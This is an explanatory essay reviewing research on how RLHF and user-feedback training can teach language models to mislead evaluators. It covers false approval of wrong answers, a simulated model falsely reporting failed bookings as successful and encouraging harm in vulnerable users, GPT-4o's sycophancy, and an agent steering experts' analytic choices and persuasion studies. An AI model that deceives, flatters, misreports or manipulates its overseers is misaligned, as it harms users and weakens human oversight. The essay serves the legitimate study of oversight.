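The theory does not show whether training makes a model better at misleading actual people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs, and paid people to judge each model's output from before and after training.

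In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Each passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage but had only three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Their verdicts were checked against the judgments of readers with no time limit in the reading task and against a full set of software tests in the programming task.

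The researchers used three rewards in training. For reading, they used two reward models separately, one that imitated human judgments of this kind of argument and a general one that they trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

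| Task and training reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setup and 18.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions.

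The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators did worse after the model was trained, with the share ranging from 71% to 90% depending on the setup.

The trained reading model backed its wrong answers with more believable invented evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on tests instead, and some of its wrong programs passed every test they wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed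 code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues studied.

A second team, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, then examined the experiment's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the result may come from serious bugs. During training, the code cut off each story after roughly the first tenth. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question in more than 86% of cases. The reward model received none of the story and had to base its scores on the question, the two answers and the argument alone.

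In the approval example, accuracy didn't improve because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to above 70% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the choice of model or the wording of the instructions must also have mattered.

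They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so their evidence also has a gap. A model that is right 70% of the time could still have become better at defending its remaining errors, and only human evaluators could show whether it had. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

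Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the supervision to be flawed. They never instructed the model to deceive and never rewarded deception as such. They withheld the story from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long text either, and said that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that the boundary between intended and unintended is debatable.

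The reply is convincing about intent but much less so about the paper's claim that this was a standard pipeline, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text will normally let it read the text. The paper didn't mention the cuts or the missing story, so its readers could not take them into account.

Despite the critique, nobody has refuted the human data, in which evaluators approved many more of the trained models' wrong answers. So a model that learns to satisfy a reward given without a reliable check of its work may also become more convincing to people who had no part in setting that reward. Such rewards exist outside the laboratory, for example when a rater scores an agent's report without seeing what the agent did. But the increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are not estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The critique weakens the programming result less, though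 that result is based on ten students and only just reached statistical significance.

### Approval from users

Paid raters usually judge conversations unrelated to their own lives. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot are rating answers about their own problems, without guidelines, and they sometimes badly want a particular answer. Developers are tempted to train on this feedback because it is free.

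For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small model that Meta had already trained for safety and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The simulated users asked for emotional support, advice about a risky choice, political opinions or help with a booking. Carroll also criticized the Wen experiment, but he was not objecting to the idea that feedback can teach models to mislead.

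In the booking case, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, which is a clear example of deceptive inflation. In the support conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then reduced the share of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

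Such a small group is enough because the model can gain reward by treating it differently without losing any from other users. Suppose that 2% of users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, while the other 98% do the opposite. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96, while one that encourages the 2% and gives everyone else sound advice earns 1.00. This difference will be hard to detect in an evaluation that averages over all users.

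Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change, and the remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on those tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking case, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

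The experiments used only simulated users, which were cruder than real people. The researchers generated the susceptible ones from a description of someone gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They report that the exact cue did not matter, but it is an open question whether real users who reward harmful answers are as easy to identify.

Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters are harder to target than users. The model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A rater who chats with the model before scoring it is an exception, because the conversation reveals something about the rater. A reviewer who spends all day with one coding agent is more like a user in this respect. If the developer trains on that reviewer's approvals, the agent could in principle learn how to win approval from that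 type of person.

A model may adapt to someone without being trained on their feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models.

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

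Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the shift larger. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI called this an early assessment. The case shows that a company can ship a sycophantic model after training on users' approval, and the clicks probably contributed. We can't tell how much of the sycophancy they caused, because OpenAI published no comparison with a version that left them out.

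It is clearer why the checks before release failed. OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users approved, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to pass it.

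OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it will give more weight to the judgment of testers who work with the model directly.

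## How experts come to adopt an AI's reasons

Expert testers can warn a company about a misleading model only if they judge its work for themselves, but people who work closely with an AI often adopt its view instead.

### Deference and reasonable trust

*Deference* means adopting an AI's view because the AI holds it or argues for it, without an independent check. Two biases can lead to it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. *Anchoring*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first suggestion, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite tendency, in which people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than humans overall.

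To an observer, deference can look just like reasonable trust in a reliable adviser. Suppose an AI answers 90% of some kind of question correctly, and a person working alone answers 70% correctly. Anyone who only wants the right answer should follow the AI, unless they can tell when it is wrong. But a company employs an overseer to catch the 10% the AI gets wrong, which an overseer who always follows the AI cannot do.

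An overseer should therefore agree with the AI much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so the gap between t and f in the approval formula above should be large. Measuring that gap requires a ground truth, which many expert decisions lack.

### A trial with a coin toss

Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), the paper behind that post, tested this assumption in a randomized trial.

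The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and had decided that the service should raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

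The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. They also had to choose a statistical method, whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and whether to give large producers more weight than small ones. A competent analyst could defend either option each time. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%.

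For each of these four decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the participant's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side. No participant suspected that the agent's position was assigned.

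On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So about 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The table shows this effect and the three others the researchers had registered. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the coin toss made no difference.

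| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching after already taking a side | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule them out. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Suppose one set of choices gives an estimated gain of 5% and another gives 2%. An agent that steers the analyst to the first set does not need to argue for extending the service, because an analyst who sees a 5% gain will probably recommend it anyway. In an exploratory analysis, which way the agent leaned on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations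 to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate, and the trial did not measure how often these analysts would have accepted a bad argument. The trial also used only one task and synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but it seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect.

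In the trial, a coin toss decided which side the agent took, so the agent pushed different analysts in different directions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, without coin tosses, one popular model could push thousands of analysts the same way, and their agreement would look like a consensus among experts.

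The agent also seems to have been useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses that used AI and 55% of those that didn't. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. This comparison is much weaker than the main result, because only 11 people worked without AI and they had chosen to do so. Still, an analyst may have good reason to trust the agent's code. It would be a mistake to extend that trust to the question of what a cooperative should count as productivity, because the ability to write correct code is little help in answering it.

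### Persuaded or just going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues do not settle whether the agent's arguments convinced the analysts or whether the analysts thought both options were acceptable and let the agent choose.

Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other one. This is the best evidence for persuasion because indifference doesn't easily explain it, although some analysts may have held their first view loosely. More than half of all participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

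In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks more like going along with the agent than being talked out of an existing view.

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is compatible with either account. Someone who never thought about a choice and then has to justify it will naturally use the reasons they have just read. The participants who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily hiding its role, since "the agent suggested it" is not a reason for measuring yield per hectare. Whatever the cause, readers could tell little from the written explanations about how much the agent had influenced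 the analysis.

To separate the two accounts, researchers could give the same analysts a similar task a week later, without the agent. Those it had persuaded should tend to choose the same options again, while those who had gone along should do so less consistently. The remedy would depend on the result. Hearing the opposing case might help a persuaded analyst, but one who is going along first needs a reason to form an opinion, such as having to record one before seeing the AI's.

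Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元. That description seems too strong, because participants could read and reject every reason the agent gave. But they could not have known that the agent would have argued just as readily for the other option. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and participants took its arguments as ordinary advice.

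### Suggestions that come without reasons

The coin-toss trial can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its simply having a preference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues showed people suggestions presented as an AI's, with no argument attached. They recruited 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong suggestion.

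Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They approved more wrong suggestions than the other workers but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A company that tracked only accuracy would miss that the extra step had increased false approvals. A reviewer who can approve with one click but has to explain a rejection has a similar incentive to approve.

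Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it, so a larger one might work, but the researchers also suspect that many workers were already trying as hard as they could. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones made no clear difference either, so a few early errors may not be enough to make people wary.

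Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more right ones. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, another trait of sceptical people might explain this. The workers who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts.

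Whether workers caught an error depended most on the knowledge needed to spot it. They corrected 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, so they don't seem to have paused over the errors they missed. Because no comparison group saw the same suggestions labelled as a human's work, we can't tell how much of this was due to automation bias and how much to anchoring or the difficulty of the tables.

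### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An AI's explanation helps people judge a claim when the AI is right and can make their judgments worse when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool fact-checkers, and half were true. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

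| Workers' accuracy | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were 14 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with no help. They followed the wrong verdict 65% of the time. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was faulty.

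The workers' score of 74% was far better than 59%, and reading an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. But a worker who copied ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%. The workers caught some of its errors but lost more by rejecting its correct answers. If they had been overseers, they would have made the final verdicts slightly less accurate.

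Danry and colleagues tested deliberately false explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. A false label persuaded people more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it appeared alone, and deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds best without having to fit the facts.

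Whether an explanation helps someone spot an error depends partly on what it contains. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 308 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the answer came with sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. The finding about contradictions makes the disputed RLHF experiment more worrying, because the trained reading model there contradicted itself less often while defending wrong answers.

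*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026), a successor to that study, used harder questions and newer models. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

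People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, by the accuracy figures in the paper, about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised these rates to 75% and 58%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. Their figures seem to support a slightly milder conclusion, because acceptance of right answers rose more. With only 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could also be chance. The group that saw arguments both for and against each answer accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. That was the widest gap of the three groups, but still far from a reliable check.

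An adviser with a hidden aim can do more damage. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had four options, one designed to be best. Some advisers were secretly told to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind. Developers often ask raters how helpful an answer is, so a reward model trained on ratings like these would give the misaligned advisers high scores.

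### What expertise protects against

Experts are more likely to catch a false statement because they know what is true. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill use the same agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

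Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. A model judged both expertise and outcomes from the transcripts, and it counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, so the two measures are not fully independent. Success also meant that users got what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, which is quite different from catching a misleading report. Experts also had more to check, because each of their instructions produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for a novice.

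In the coin-toss trial, expertise offered no clear protection against the agent's influence. All the participants had passed a test in causal inference and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, though nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家 reports that experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it had no novices for comparison. But the participants followed a coin toss 86% of the time, which suggests that expertise did not protect them strongly.

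One explanation for these results is that expertise helps people find errors but protects them much less from one-sided advice. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that noticing a wrong suggestion and noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted are different skills. He cites an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing a manipulated listing price. The price influenced them as much as it influenced students, but the students admitted this and the agents mostly denied it. The coin-toss trial contained no error to find, so knowing more statistics would have helped analysts only if they had also considered the other option's advantages.

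Most raters judge short items on subjects they may not know well, so they are more like the crowdworkers in these experiments than the analysts. The results for wrong explanations therefore apply to them fairly directly, except that a rater who compares two answers may see a good argument for each. That should help if one answer is right, but if both are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error. People who correct labels that an AI has already filled in, including moderators who start from a model's account of a post, are more like the workers who checked emissions figures.

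The coin-toss trial bears mainly on reviewers who work alongside an agent and then approve its plans. It also suggests a problem for reviewers of the finished work, who haven't spoken to the agent but will often read its arguments in a colleague's words, without attribution. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who checks the code and calculations may find nothing wrong. If they then ask the same model for a second opinion, it will probably prefer the same options again, and they may count that as independent support.

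## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and whether reviewers differ

The agent in the coin-toss trial influenced analysts while helping them with their work. Other researchers have measured how much a model can change people's opinions when persuasion is its only task. Most of their participants were members of the public talking about politics, money or charity, so the results apply to overseers only if overseers respond to persuasion in similar ways. The researchers also counted any change of view as persuasion, whether the model's claims were true or false.

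### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly chosen partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

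The researchers gave the human experts a lot of help. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows effects relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

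| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

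Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked better, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limited AI was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study, so keeping a model's messages short doesn't make them harmless.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, for which the firm had been fundraising for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that we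 may not be able to infer much about ordinary donations from fractions of a pound. That seems right, although a reviewer also gives up very little by clicking "approve".

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

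### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive in an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

Of the eight instructions tested, telling the model to present a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the model to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 study found a similar pattern, with about 37 checkable claims in a normal AI conversation and 12 when the researchers slowed the AI down. Neither study varied only the number of claims, so some of this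 effect may come from length or apparent effort.

Training also affected persuasiveness. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method is similar to the use of reward models in RLHF, except that it rewards a change of opinion instead of a rater's approval. Commercial training can also make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while the researchers estimate that ten times more computing power in a model's initial training adds only about 1.6 points. Outsiders can't tell which change in OpenAI's training was responsible.

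Personalisation added little. Giving models information about a person's views and background improved persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one. But those models talked with each person only briefly, so the result may not hold for an agent that has had months to learn what one reviewer approves.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version's share was also 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

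Participants in the 2026 study were poor at noticing the false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A rater who takes a lot of detail as a sign of careful research could therefore reward the same detail that makes an answer persuasive and unreliable.

### Why an earlier review found no advantage

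*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), measured with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results.

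Their search ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons they included, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. The format probably matters a great deal, because a person writing one message can take as long as they need, but in a live conversation they have to find facts and type quickly, which is where the AI had its advantage in the 2026 study.

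The meta-analysis offers only weak support for this explanation. Format made no significant difference when Hölbling and colleagues examined it alone. It made a large difference when they considered model, format and topic together, but the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. That is hard to believe and suggests that 12 comparisons were too few for this analysis.

The 2025 experiments directly compared conversations with written messages, though only for AI. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

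### Advisers with hidden aims

The models in these experiments argued openly for one side. A model manipulating a reviewer into approving something harmful would more likely pose as a helpful colleague. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in the 233-person experiment on financial and emotional decisions, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of the emotional decisions after talking to an adviser with a hidden aim, compared with 13% after talking to a neutral one. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with a hidden aim and either 28% or 36% with a neutral adviser (the paper gives both figures).

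One of the two misaligned advisers also had a list of psychological tactics, but people switched to harmful options about equally often with either adviser. In the financial scenarios, 29% of the people who talked to the adviser with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the other adviser. Noticing that something was wrong therefore doesn't seem to have helped much. However, the choices were hypothetical, and both advisers used GPT-4o and knew the participants' personality traits.

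Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation suggests caution about applying any of these results to a new setting. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over the information cards was largest for financial choices (investments) and smallest for health choices (food supplements). When they gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing health preferences. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the conversations about policy, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. Given this much variation between topics, persuasion could easily be different in code review too.

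### The missing effect in the world

Linch thinks AI's persuasive ability currently lies somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch gives the experiments less weight than the lack of visible effects, which one might expect to see by now if models out-persuade professionals. But Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including building relationships, capturing attention and influencing whole populations. A model could be mediocre at most of these and still out-persuade a professional in a 14-minute text conversation.

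*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks at the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people contacted.

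The election result is weak evidence, because many things influence voters and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point effect from AI adverts. The chatbot figures are more useful, but they mainly show that people didn't reply. The cost of reaching people also shrinks AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with that cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

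Experiments may also underestimate what models can do, because researchers usually have to follow ethical rules. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments for a Reddit debating forum. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings placed the model's arguments around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's comments on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Its accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much the lying helped.

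In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that models are within the human range of persuasiveness today but could soon exceed the best human persuaders. Weak effects in one election can't show whether that forecast is right.

Tadepalli explains the gap by describing experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to read long, detailed messages from a source they tend to trust. Like Simon's point about attention, this explanation is more reassuring about elections than about overseers.

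### From voters to overseers

Overseers give a model's text different kinds of attention. GlobalLogic's raters had about as much time for each task as participants spent in these conversations. A moderator working at the Berlin pace has no time to take in 37 claims, but a short, confident summary could still have an effect. Reviewers may read an agent's text all day, and we can't tell from a single conversation how that repetition affects their judgment.

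Many raters and moderators never converse with the model, so the result for static messages applies to them better than the headline figures do. Static messages still had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation. Reviewers of coding agents can ask questions, which helps them find errors but also gives the agent more chances to argue.

Overseers also have a duty to doubt what they read, and they usually know that a model wrote it. Hölbling and colleagues describe a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine it more closely. But knowing that they are talking to an AI can make people resist less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a model wrote all the replies. People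 argued less with the supposed AI and were more persuaded by it, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

Reviewers have a better reason to argue than raters do, because a coding agent will often revise its work in response to an objection, whereas a rater can't change the answer on the screen. Tomaino's result may therefore apply better to raters. But even people who are supposed to be skeptical may not be, as when most of Anthropic's testers approved the seeded command.

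The biggest difference is that overseers can often check what they are told. A policy question has no correct answer to check against, and Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the study's invented organisations. A reviewer can run a test or list the files that a command would delete. When such a check is quick and decisive, a persuasive explanation matters only if it convinces the reviewer to skip the check. These experiments didn't measure how often that happens. Other judgments, such as whether a post is hateful or a research plan is sensible, have no quick check, and an overseer making them is in a position much closer to a voter's.

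A shift in opinion must also be large enough to change the reviewer's verdict. Suppose reviewers rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that a harmful change is safe, and approve it if their rating is above 80. Also suppose that their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and that the agent's argument raises every rating by 10 points.

| Average confidence before the argument | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
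|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 31% |
| 40 | 2% | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same argument can matter a great deal in a doubtful case and much less in an obviously bad one. The effect fades over several months, but that offers little protection here, because by then the command has run and the rater's choice may already be in the training data.

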